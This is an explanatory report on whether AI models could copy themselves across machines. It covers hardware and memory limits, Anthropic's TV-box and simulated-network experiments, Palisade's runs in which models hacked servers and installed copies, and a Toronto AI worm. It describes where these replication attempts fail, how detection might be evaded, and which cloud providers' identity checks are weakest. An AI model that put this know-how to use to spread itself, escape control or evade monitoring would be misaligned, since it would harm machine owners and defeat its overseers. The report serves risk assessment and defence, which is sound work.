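A working copy needs enough memory to hold its weights, and most ordinary machines don't have enough for the better open-weight models. A good gaming computer has perhaps a quarter of the 80 gigabytes of GPU memory that each agent had in the Fudan tests, and a cheap TV box has about 4 gigabytes.

### Memory

A model produces text one token at a time and uses its weights again for every token, so the computer has to keep the weights in memory, where the processor can reach them quickly. If they don't fit, the computer can keep fetching them from disk, but that is usually far too slow for the model to do anything useful.

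A simple formula gives the memory that the weights take up:

gigabytes ≈ billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, so a model with 27 billion weights needs 54 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to 4 bits cuts this to 13.5 gigabytes, small enough for a good gaming computer.

| Weights | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Hardware that could hold the 4-bit version |
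|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 0.5 GB | A cheap single-board computer |
| 9 billion | 18 GB | 4.5 GB | A home computer with an 8 GB graphics card |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | A gaming computer with a 24 GB graphics card |
| 320 billion (GLM-5.3) | 640 GB | 160 GB | A server with several data-centre GPUs |

Real files are often somewhat larger than the formula predicts. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, used a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights, and the file was 768 megabytes instead of the predicted 500. That is about 6 bits per weight, probably because compressed files usually keep some weights at higher precision.

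The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. It stores some intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to redo its calculations on the whole text for every new one. Suppose a model with 27 billion weights has 64 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at 2 bytes per number. That is about a quarter of a megabyte per token, so 32,000 tokens take up 8.4 gigabytes. With the 4-bit weights, the total is about 22 gigabytes, which fits on a 24-gigabyte graphics card but not on a 16-gigabyte one.

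Working memory matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because the harness adds every command and its output to the history. Some newer model designs store much less per token. A harness can also discard old text, but the agent may then lose information it needs.

### What the smaller form costs in quality

Rounding a weight from 16 bits to 4 reduces the number of values it can take from 65,536 to 16. To limit the error, small groups of weights share a scaling factor that fits the 16 values to the group. A good 4-bit version of a large model usually scores within a few percentage points of the original on standard tests. Small models tend to lose more, and quality drops faster below 4 bits.

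For a fixed amount of memory, a larger model at 4 bits usually performs better than a smaller one at 16 bits. A 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits takes up 14 gigabytes, about as much as the 27-billion-weight model at 4 bits, but is generally much weaker.

A small loss on standard tests can still matter over a long task. If compression lowered the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98%, the chance of 30 steps without a mistake would fall from 74% to 55%. (Agents recover from many of their mistakes, so the real loss is probably smaller.)

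Saxton ran a very small model on the 4-gigabyte computer that controls the lights in his house, with three rules and a list of three devices it could operate. It followed the rules, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. One informal trial can't separate the effects of compression from those of having so few weights, but a model this unreliable would not get far with a 30-step task.

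### Slow memory and slow connections

A model that fits in memory can still be too slow to be useful. To produce each token, the processor has to read from memory every weight that it uses, which sets an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ gigabytes the memory can deliver per second ÷ gigabytes read per token

The memory on a fast gaming card delivers about 1,000 gigabytes per second, so our 27-billion-weight model at 4 bits could produce at most 74 tokens per second. Ordinary desktop memory delivers around 80 gigabytes per second, which lowers the limit to about six. A cheap device with memory running at 10 gigabytes per second would produce less than one token per second, even if it had room for the model.

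Some models reduce this problem by using only some of their weights for each token. Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B has 26 billion weights but uses only about 4 billion per token, so it reads far less from memory than an ordinary model of its size. It still has to hold all 26 billion in memory, because the weights it needs change from token to token.

Slowness also makes a model less capable in practice. Many recent models do better on hard problems when they write thousands of tokens of reasoning before acting. At one token per second, 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take 83 minutes, and an agent might need that much reasoning at every step.

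Spreading also depends on the network connection. Sending 13.5 gigabytes takes about 90 minutes on a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second, but 11 seconds on a 10-gigabit link in a data centre. GLM-5.3, at 160 gigabytes, would take almost 18 hours on the home connection. The experts who told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes would be conspicuous had a strong point about the largest open models, but it is much weaker for small ones. Zhou and Freeman add that a replica could download the weights again from a public site, in which case the infected machine's slow upload speed wouldn't matter.

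A model too big for one machine can run on several, with each machine holding some of the weights. But every token then has to pass through all of them. If 15 machines sat in different homes and each hand-off took 50 milliseconds, the hand-offs alone would add three quarters of a second to every token. The model also runs only when all the machines are available. If each were available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be available together only 46% of the time.

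### Who owns suitable machines?

Nobody publishes an exact count of suitable GPUs, but there are many. Nvidia, the largest maker, sells millions of data-centre GPUs each year, mostly to cloud companies and AI developers. Graphics cards for home computers sell in the tens of millions a year. Most of these cards have between 8 and 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for a 9-billion-weight model at 4 bits but not for a 27-billion-weight model with a long history. Cheap connected devices are even more numerous but have the least memory.

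A replica needs only one suitable machine at a time, so the total supply is not much of an obstacle. Access is harder, because the best hardware belongs to organisations that charge for its use and often employ people to monitor it. Most unmonitored devices are too weak to run a good model.

Zhou and Freeman call data-centre GPUs a "clear, high-value target" for malware that carries a model with it. However, The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that their experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

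### How much ability fits in a small model

The amount of memory needed for a given ability has been falling because developers keep improving small models. In Air and colleagues' intrusion experiments, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B broke into a machine and copied itself in 33% of attempts. Qwen3.5-122B, which is one generation older and has more than four times as many weights, succeeded in 6% to 19%. At 4 bits, the older model's weights take up 61 gigabytes, which requires a data-centre GPU, while the newer model's take up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on hardware that a hobbyist might own.

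This is one pair of models on one kind of task, so it is weak evidence for the usual rate of improvement. But the direction fits the progress since ARC Evals' tests in 2023.

There must be some limit to how much ability developers can fit into a few gigabytes. Small models store fewer facts than large ones, for instance, but an agent with an internet connection can look up many of the facts it lacks. Nobody knows how close today's small models are to the limit for practical work on computers.

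### Anthropic's experiments with home devices

Zhou and Freeman studied whether a model could operate without a data centre. News reports often conflated their experiments, so it helps to treat them separately. The details below come from the study and from Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) and The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

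| What the researchers tested | Machines | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting inference running on unfamiliar hardware | Nine types of hardware | Qwen3.5-9B, setting up Llama 3.1 8B | Succeeded on eight types |
| Running one model across many cheap devices | 15 physical Android TV boxes | Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.39 tokens per second |
| Spreading through a network | Eight cloud machines imitating Android devices | GLM-5.2, running on a separate server | Reached all eight in four of five trials |

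The TV boxes cost about $55 each, or $825 for all 15. No single box could hold Gemma, because each had 4 gigabytes of memory and the model's weights would take up about 13 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight. The model did run when split across the boxes, but it produced only one token every 2.6 seconds. At that speed, a 100-word paragraph would take almost six minutes.

In this demonstration, the researchers bought the boxes and connected them to one another, and nothing spread from box to box. The result is good evidence that cheap hardware can run a fairly capable model, but it isn't evidence about whether a model could find and take over that hardware by itself.

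In the hardware test, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on eight of the nine types, though this does not mean that it succeeded in eight of every nine attempts. Nolan reports that success at the set-up task began at 45% and rose as high as 84% after earlier copies left notes for later ones. Red Code adds that advice from Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, made no measurable difference.

One possible reason is that the small model mostly lacked particular facts about the devices, which notes from earlier attempts supplied and general advice did not. Whatever the reason, such notes could help replicas get better at the job without any change to their weights, so a forecast based on a first attempt may underestimate what the tenth generation could do.

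Qwen set up a different model, so this was not a test of replication. The work is probably much the same, since the two models are nearly equal in size. But a model with 9 billion weights needs 4.5 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits, slightly more than one of Anthropic's TV boxes has in total.

### The simulated network

Only the last experiment tested spreading. Zhou and Freeman put a program on one of eight simulated devices and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that completed the whole cycle. Open-weight models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Larger models had shown the same weakness in earlier component tests.

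Four successes in five trials is a small sample, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The researchers had also made the task easier in several ways:

- The devices let anyone in without a login, so the models did not have to break into them. Zhou and Freeman therefore call the result an upper bound on success in the real world.
- The devices were simulations on cloud machines, behind a firewall that kept the experiment off the internet.
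- The researchers told the models to spread.
- GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server, because the simulated devices were too small for it.

The most important simplification for judging hardware limits is that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server. It put working models on other machines but did not copy itself there, so switching off the server would have stopped the spread. Zhou and Freeman warn of a replicator with "no centralized point to shut off". The test shows that a large open model can direct the process, but for the warning to come true, a model small enough to run on the other machines would have to direct it equally well.

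Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this. Saxton quotes them as writing "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", which is a much more modest claim than some of the headlines.

### How fast would it spread?

Zhou and Freeman estimated that a replicator on cheap devices would take days to double in number. According to Red Code, preparing a device would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B directing the work, and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma.

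Better hardware greatly reduces the time needed. The Decoder reports that in one of Air and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-27B took about 50 minutes for each successful jump from one computer to the next, including the time to break in. The target machines had suitable GPUs. The estimate for Gemma, a model of almost the same size, is 85 to 180 times longer for a task that did not include breaking in.

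Slow spread gives defenders more time to remove replicas. Using the same simple model as in the first section, suppose a replica needs four days on average to produce another. If defenders removed the average replica in less than four days, the population would shrink. If they removed replicas in an hour or two, as might happen in a well-run data centre, even the 50-minute model would have trouble spreading. On home devices that nobody checks for months, replicas that needed four days to copy themselves could still spread. A population that doubled every three days with no removals would grow from one to about a thousand in a month.

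However, the doubling time could be misleading for a model split across several devices. A replica that needs 15 devices has to take over 15 more to make a second copy, and it stops working if it loses a device it can't replace. Counting infected devices would then overstate the number of working replicas.

### The critics

Dunya News' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate and wreak havoc* (2026) reports cybersecurity experts' objections that models are too big to move efficiently and could not get enough computing power to run independently. These objections are right about the best open models. GLM-5.3 would take most of a day to upload from an ordinary home and would need a server with several large GPUs. But the objections are unconvincing for a model with 27 billion weights, which a home connection can send in an hour and a half and a single good graphics card can run at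 a useful speed.

Running a small model on cheap TV boxes weakens the claim that replicas could never find enough computing power outside data centres, which had been one of the main reasons for dismissing the idea of self-sustaining replicas. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that it did not amount to a security crisis, and he is right. He also saw signs of "vendor exaggeration", and Anthropic does have a commercial interest here.

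Gregory Kurtzer went further and argued that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He is largely right about the first two, since the model directing the spread did not copy itself and the devices required no hacking. Whether the experiments showed agency depends on what he means by the term, and the Fudan group's reply that the agent has to work out the steps for itself applies here too. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections, according to the Dispute Index. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick took the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

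Jessica Ji, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Reuters that the likelihood of models spreading by themselves was unknown, "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". These experiments can't support a much stronger conclusion, because they tested whether some of the pieces work, not how often anyone would put them together or what would happen next.

### Will small models catch up by the end of 2026?

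Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with 30 billion weights or fewer would match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. They called the estimate rough. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so the forecast implies that small models would be only about six months behind a much larger one.

That is fast but plausible, given how easily Qwen3.6-27B outperformed a much larger model from the previous generation. The main reason for doubt is that small models fail at joining steps together. If progress on long tasks lags behind general progress, as AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 suggested it might, a trend based on average ability would give too early a date. The date could also be too late, because success over a long chain of steps rises steeply once the individual steps become reliable. A small model could therefore go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding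 within one or two releases.

An error of a few months in the forecast would make little difference to the argument. Even if the forecast is correct, a small model that matched GLM-5.2 would be able to spread through a simulated network of devices with no logins, but not necessarily break into real devices. It would also have trouble fitting on them. At 4 bits, 30 billion weights take up 15 gigabytes, nearly all the combined memory of four TV boxes, which also need memory for their own software. Zhou and Freeman also treat this as a separate stage, writing that small replicators carrying their own weights "may be possible soon after".

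The first such replicators would probably do better on gaming computers than on smart ovens. A gaming computer with a 24-gigabyte card can hold the whole model, so it can support a complete replica without the delays and fragility of splitting the model across devices. However, there are far fewer gaming computers than TV boxes, and their owners are more likely to notice a graphics card running at full load.

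### A limit that moves

The hardware needed for self-replication depends on the smallest model that can do the job. That model has been shrinking quickly, so the requirement has been falling. GLM-5.3 at 4 bits will still need 160 gigabytes next year, but a replicator can be any model that is capable enough.

Most of the change in the next few years will probably come from better models rather than better hardware. People keep TV boxes and home computers for years, while developers release better small models every few months. Once an improved model's weights are public, it can run on every suitable machine that already exists. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company as saying that people should make their systems harder to spread through but also prepare for replicators that "are here to stay". Making systems harder to spread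 through is sensible whether or not the forecast comes true, since requiring a proper login makes a device harder for any malicious program to enter.

The gap between good and bad hardware seems likely to last. A replica on cheap devices will be slower than one in a data centre and will have to use a weaker model, while defenders can use the best models on the fastest machines. To keep up, a replicator would have to rent better GPUs or take them from someone else.

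## Can models break into machines and copy themselves there?

Open-weight models can break into deliberately vulnerable machines and leave working copies there. Two research groups showed this in 2026, one by attacking servers one at a time and the other by releasing a worm into a simulated company network. Nobody was defending the machines in either study, and the researchers made sure every target had a way in.

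### Palisade's attacks on single servers

The May study by Air and colleagues at the security lab Palisade Research is the stricter test of copying because the open-weight models had to move their own weights. In the basic set-up, the attacking model and its target ran in two containers on the same GPU server. The target hosted a small web application with one common, easy security flaw. The researchers told the model which machine to attack and to copy itself there. They left it to find the flaw, take control of the machine and get the copy running.

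The best open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, left a working copy of itself in 16 of 48 runs, or 33%. The much larger Qwen3.5-122B did so in 9 of 47, or 19%. With samples this small, the true rates could be about 22% to 47% for the first model and 10% to 33% for the second. The smaller model's lead may be partly due to chance or to the different harnesses the two models ran in.

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. Counting every run, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 27% and Qwen3.5-122B in only 7%, because the larger model refused so often. It refused 62% of runs against the first target, none of 114 against a second, and 78% of 421 in a third round, although the task was much the same each time. Refusals this inconsistent are not a reliable safeguard, even before anyone tries to remove them.

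### Where the runs failed

Air and colleagues recorded how far each run got. The table follows the 47 runs in which Qwen3.5-122B did not refuse.

| Milestone | Runs that reached it | Share of runs at the previous milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Did not refuse | 47 | |
| Found the web application | 45 | 96% |
| Obtained login details | 34 | 76% |
| Logged in to the target | 31 | 91% |
| Gained full control of it | 30 | 97% |
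| Began the copying stage | 15 | 50% |
| Found the model files | 12 | 80% |
| Copied the weights across | 9 | 75% |
| Started the copy | 9 | 100% |
| Got an answer from the copy | 9 | 100% |

Breaking in was easier for the model than copying itself. It took control of the target in 30 of 47 runs (64%), but only 9 of those 30 (30%) ended with a working copy, an overall success rate of 19%. The biggest loss came between the two stages, because in 15 runs the model had full control of the machine but never began copying. 18 runs (38%) would have succeeded if it had begun copying in all 30 and the later steps had gone as well as they did in the runs where it did begin.

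Air and colleagues attribute most failures after copying began to transfers that timed out and to the model filling its context window, and they distinguish these problems from limits on capability. That is a little generous, since every replica would have the same context limit, but both are ordinary engineering problems and unlikely to last.

Other models failed at different steps. Qwen3.6-27B took control of the target in 28 runs and copied its weights in 27 of them, but got only 16 of the copies running. The older Qwen3.5-35B took control nine times but never found the files it was supposed to copy. No single step stopped every model, which suggests that the copying stage has no lasting technical barrier.

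### What the 81% measures

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 81%, the study's most widely reported figure, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Live Science quotes Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School as saying that this trajectory is what is "genuinely new".

The trajectory is real, but it isn't a trajectory in hacking.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took control of the target | Left a working copy |
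|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

Claude Opus 4 took control of the target every time, so all of the improvement came in the later steps of moving the files and getting a model to run on the new machine. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. GPT-5 logged in to the target in 45 of 47 runs but never produced a working copy, while GPT-5.4 produced one in 12 of 36 runs. These results show that models have become much better at the system administration that follows a break-in, but the targets were evidently too easy to show whether models had become better at breaking in.

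The researchers gave the Claude models the weights of Qwen3.5-122B to install, because Anthropic keeps Claude's own weights on its servers. No Claude model copied itself, so the 81% measures how well a strong model can set up a weaker one. If the process continued, Qwen would have to carry out the next attack, and its success rate is much lower.

Air and colleagues use the figure to estimate how well open-weight models will do once they are as capable as Claude Opus 4.6. If the lag of four to seven months in cyber capability that AISI measured in July holds, open-weight models should have reached that level between June and September 2026. Today's best open models would therefore probably do much better than 33% on the same test. But they are also far larger than Qwen3.6-27B, so they would find far fewer machines that could hold them.

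### A chain of four machines

Replication stops if the copies can't copy themselves, so Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could carry out attacks. They saved machines on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself, then restarted the copies to attack new targets with different flaws. Excluding refusals, the copies succeeded in 9% of runs in the second round and 6% in the third, down from 19% in the first.

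The copies were no worse at breaking in, taking control of the target in 94% and 96% of runs. The drop in success again came at the copying stage, possibly because a machine set up by an agent is messier to work from than one prepared by researchers. A replica with a 6% success rate needs about 16 attempts, on average, to produce one successor, and it needs somewhere to make them.

In a more realistic demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada and left it alone. It broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy there did the same to one in India. Each server had a different flaw. The three jumps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and the last copy was working when the researchers stopped the experiment.

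This is good evidence that a replica can keep replicating without human help and that distance hardly matters, but we can't infer much from it about how often a chain would get that far. At the 33% rate the model achieved against the first target, three successes in a row would happen only about once in 27 tries. The researchers had also put the next server's address on each machine and chosen only servers with a suitable GPU.

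### The Toronto worm

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, a group led from the University of Toronto, tested something closer to an outbreak. They built a network of 33 virtual machines (computers simulated in software) to imitate a company's servers, workstations and connected devices. Every machine had at least one security flaw of a kind attackers exploit in real networks.

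The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Guan and colleagues withheld the model's name and much of the worm's design so that criminals could not rebuild it. In each of 15 runs, they released the worm on one machine, with no information about the others, and let it run for seven days.

On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and launched copies of itself on 20.4 of them. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. The worm occasionally rewrote its own code, so the researchers checked the machines directly rather than relying only on its logs.

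Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the worm correctly identified. The mistake makes little practical difference, but Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, reports that the worm broke into nearly three-quarters of the machines, and Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* repeats the 73.8%. The share of machines that ended up running a copy, 61.8%, is correct.

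Individual attacks succeeded 44% of the time. In about two-thirds of the failures, the worm had identified the right flaw and chosen a suitable approach but had written faulty code. It made up for failures by trying again, often from a different machine. Retrying helped less on some machines, and about ten of the 33 were never compromised during the week. These machines were probably harder for this model, because if every attempt had an independent 44% chance, at least one of six would succeed 97% of the time.

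Once the worm controlled a machine, it launched a copy 88% of the time. That rate depended on purpose-built tools that did most of the routine work, because the model had kept making errors when it tried to do that work unaided. Including the tools is fair when judging deliberate release, since a malicious programmer would write some too. But 88% is too high an estimate for a model escaping by itself, because it would have to build the tools first.

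Guan and colleagues also included three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Given published information about the flaws, the worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). For two of the three machines, that information included exploit instructions, so this was partly a test of following directions. Still, the result means that the model can use flaws published after its training. Each newly published flaw creates new targets until owners install the fix.

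### The model stayed outside the network

In the main Toronto runs, the copies did not contain the model. The researchers had only 30 GPUs and wanted to run all 15 experiments at once, so they put the GPUs in a shared pool outside the simulated network. Five of the 33 machines stood in for GPU servers but had no GPUs. When a copy needed the model, its request passed back through earlier copies to the first infected machine and then to the pool.

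The average of 20.4 is therefore for copies of the agent program, not complete replicas. Switching off the first machine would have cut every copy off from the model. The main runs could not show what Guan and colleagues claim, that the worm has no single point of control whose removal would stop it, though this may be true of the design. According to The Dispute Index, critics made a similar objection to Anthropic's home-device study, in which the controlling model also ran elsewhere.

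The Hacker News (2026) clearly reported the shared pool. Goldman's article describes the worm as running models on the machines it hijacked. The design is meant to work that way, but the worm didn't do this in the runs whose results she gives.

Guan and colleagues tested full copying separately. They attached real GPUs to the five machines, gave the worm administrator access and had it install the model as well as the agent. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, or 68.8%. With so few attempts, the true rate could be from about 51% to 82%. On the same machines, it launched copies that relied on the pool in 30 of 32 attempts. Installing the model was the harder part, as in Palisade's experiment.

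Multiplying the 44% chance of breaking in by the 68.8% chance of full copying gives about 30% per attempt, close to Palisade's 33%. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the targets and harnesses were very different. But if the figure is roughly right, about one in three attacks on a vulnerable GPU machine would produce a complete replica.

Guan and colleagues argue that the shared pool did not inflate the worm's overall success, because a copy that fails to install the model can use one that is already running. This is reasonable as long as nobody is shutting those models down. They acknowledge that the pool may have made the worm faster. Each run could use an average of two GPUs from the first minute, as if the worm had already captured a few GPU machines.

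### How rare are suitable targets?

Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside a laboratory is probably finding servers that have suitable GPUs and that a model can reach and break into. Their experiments didn't measure how long this search would take, since the model always had its target's address.

Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most with enough memory to hold their model. They based this on about $472 billion of data-centre revenue and reported prices of $25,000 to $40,000 per GPU. Dividing the revenue by those prices gives 12 to 19 million GPUs, but some of the revenue came from networking equipment, so the lower half of their range looks more likely than the upper.

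Few of these GPUs are easy to attack. Suppose there are 16 million of them in 2 million servers, with eight in each. If an outsider could reach one server in a hundred, and one in a hundred of those had a flaw the model could exploit, there would be 200 targets worldwide. If both shares were one in ten, there would be 20,000. Neither research group measured either share, though these shares matter far more than whether a model succeeds in 30% or 80% of its attacks.

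A replica also has to find new targets before defenders remove it. At a success rate of 33%, it must reach three suitable machines, on average, in that time just to replace itself. Finding three might take minutes on a badly run research cluster, but most office networks may not have that many.

Palisade's public simulator removes this problem by assuming an unlimited supply of targets. It otherwise uses the measured speeds and success rates, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. With Claude Opus's success rate, one agent becomes 13,000 in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. At that rate, the copies would outnumber all the data-centre GPUs in Guan and colleagues' estimate within a day. Palisade calls the result an upper limit, but it is more useful as evidence that the supply of targets would limit how fast the copies spread.

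### Machines that borrow a GPU

The Toronto design partly gets around the shortage. An infected machine without a GPU sends its requests to one that has a GPU, so the worm can also spread to laptops, printers and cameras. In the main runs, the equivalent of two GPUs served about 20 copies, so a worm built this way needs roughly one GPU for every ten machines it infects. But at that ratio, it took about five days to reach half of a small network.

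This weakens Palisade's argument when the worm is inside an organisation that owns at least one vulnerable GPU machine. The worm can also use the ordinary machines to look for another GPU machine. But it still can't operate without finding a more powerful machine somewhere, as The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer 'worms' with AI* (2026) points out. In Guan and colleagues' network, five of the 33 machines stood in for GPU servers, which is probably a much higher share than in most companies.

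Borrowing also means that every copy relying on a GPU machine stops working if defenders find that machine or block traffic to it. Guan and colleagues reply that copies can switch to another GPU machine, but this helps only if the worm has captured more than one. The shortage of GPU machines therefore limits how fast the worm can work and how well it can survive losses, which matter more for keeping replicas running than how many machines it can infect. The shortage has little effect on that number.

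The shortage will ease as smaller models improve. A compressed version of Qwen3.6-27B would already fit on a good home graphics card, but it might do worse than the 33% that Air and colleagues measured when they ran the model on a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

### Networks that fight back

Security specialists mostly accepted that the experiments worked but doubted that they would work outside the laboratory. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, told the New York Times that there is usually a large gap between what people can do in a laboratory and the damage they can do in the world. He also said that AI systems "do weird stuff, and that can trigger security defences". Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security testing company Dvuln, told Goldman that real companies have monitoring, login barriers and other obstacles that could change the outcome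 dramatically.

Palisade and Guan and colleagues both acknowledge that their test targets were easier to break into than real systems. Palisade's targets had none of the protective layers that a real company would put around such an application, and they stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. Guan and colleagues installed no security software to detect or block an intruder, and they describe the density of vulnerable machines as artificial. On a real network, a worm would have to find the vulnerable machines among many well-maintained ones. Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network, but that network had no active defenders either, so the result doesn't show whether models can break into defended networks.

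The worm's greatest weakness is probably its many failed attacks, which Forrester notes modern security controls could detect. Taking control of 23 machines at a success rate of 44% requires about 52 attempts, of which 29 fail. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of raising an alarm that somebody acts on. The chance that all 29 go unnoticed is 0.95²⁹, or about 23%. If the chance of an alarm is only 1%, the worm goes unnoticed about 75% of the time. A modest difference in how well a company monitors its network could therefore determine whether the worm is caught.

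Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and they warn that an attacker could use the same model to avoid detection. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and a model whose attacks fail more often than not might also be bad at hiding. A more capable model would presumably be better at both attacking and hiding.

O'Reilly, like the experts who spoke to Live Science, thought that defenders could notice large model files moving across a network. Qwen3.5-122B's files total about 119 gigabytes, and a transfer that large would stand out in most offices. Air and colleagues reply that moving large models is routine in the places that own suitable GPUs. This is probably true of AI companies and research clusters, which also have many of the best targets. They add that each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while intrusions typically take ten days to detect, though the ten-day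 figure comes from intrusions in general and not from those by noisy AI agents.

Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto project, gave the strongest warning. He told the New York Times that "you have to have a perfectly secure system" to defend against such a worm. His warning is partly justified, because the Toronto worm looks for any flaw it can use, and patching one leaves the others open. WannaCry, the worm that infected more than 300,000 machines in 2017, relied on a single flaw, so one patch could stop it.

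Defenders can contain an outbreak without fixing every machine's flaws. Every machine in the test network could reach every other one, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. They write that even basic segmentation, meaning dividing a network so that each machine can reach only a few others, would "substantially limit the worm's reach".

Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that Palisade's system had performed a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. Measures that stop human intruders should also stop a model that works in the same way, which is reassuring for organisations with good security but less so for others. Ari Herbert-Voss, of the security company RunSybil, said that most organisations already have more vulnerabilities than they can realistically address. Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, called the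 Toronto result "bigger than Mythos" because it had needed only an ordinary open-weight model.

The disagreement is partly about which machines people have in mind. O'Reilly was thinking of companies with security teams, and McGraw of all the unpatched software. No published experiment shows how either worm would fare on a typical mix of the two. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) rightly classes the Toronto worm as a result on laboratory hosts and treats uncontrolled spread on the public internet as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

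Guan and colleagues also argue that such worms change the economics of attack, because the victims supply the computing power and each new infection costs the attacker nothing. Each infection does cost almost no money, but the worm can lose access to a stolen GPU as soon as the owner wonders why it is busy, and every failed attack makes that more likely. A paying customer can run a rented GPU at full load all day without raising suspicion, as long as the provider accepts the customer and the money lasts.

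## Could a model rent machines and pay for them?

A model that rents a machine doesn't have to break into anything, but it needs an account that a provider will accept and a steady income. One suitable GPU cost about $1,150 a month in November 2026. The United States does not appear to have a general rule in force requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities. For a single replica, money is probably the harder obstacle unless a person helps.

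A model with plenty of money could still fail the identity check needed to rent a machine. Even with an approved account, a model would have to keep paying or lose the machine. Air and colleagues didn't test whether a model could pass identity checks or make payments, because they supplied all the machines in their experiments.

### What providers ask for

Cloud companies usually require an email address, often a phone number, and a payment card or prepaid credit to open an account. They mainly worry about fraud, because a customer who uses a stolen card leaves the company with the bill. Large cloud companies also often set a new account's GPU allowance at zero and review any request to raise it.

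Some providers ask for an identity document before renting out a GPU, while others rent even large machines without identifying the customer. A model needs only one provider to accept it, so the least strict provider's checks matter more than the average provider's.

A provider can tell from account records which customer ran a program, but not whether the customer is who they claim to be, or whether a person is there at all. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four platforms that sell access to AI models and finds that all of them tie each request to a customer's account, though in varying depth. Anthropic also collects identity documents and biometric data in certain circumstances. These platforms sell the use of models rather than renting out GPUs, but account records have the same limits in both cases.

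A payment card partly fills this gap because a bank has normally checked the cardholder's identity, even if the provider asks for no documents. This safeguard is weaker if the provider also accepts forms of payment that don't require a bank to check the payer's identity.

AISI expected better image generators to get models past its simulated identity check. Checks that depend on something outside the model, such as an official record of a real person, are most likely to last, because even a more capable model can't get someone who doesn't exist listed in a government register.

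### The law in late 2026

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal stems from Executive Order 13984, which told the department to propose such a rule for foreigners who open or keep cloud accounts (Justia, 2024). According to a summary by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the rule would also cover foreign resellers of American cloud services and let the department restrict access for people who use those services for malicious cyber activity. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud*, describes this as a power to ban individuals or whole countries.

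The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized the proposal. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as not enacted, although its entry relies on a copy from March 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that a later order, Executive Order 14110, "imposed" identity checks on cloud companies. That overstates the order's effect, because companies would not have had to start checking until Commerce finalized the rule.

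Even if finished, the rule would not require checks on American customers or reach foreign providers that don't resell American services. Gilbert + Tobin report that Commerce believed many providers already collected the required information, so the rule would "set a baseline". Most of the benefit would come from providers that now collect very little, which are also the ones most likely to rent to a model.

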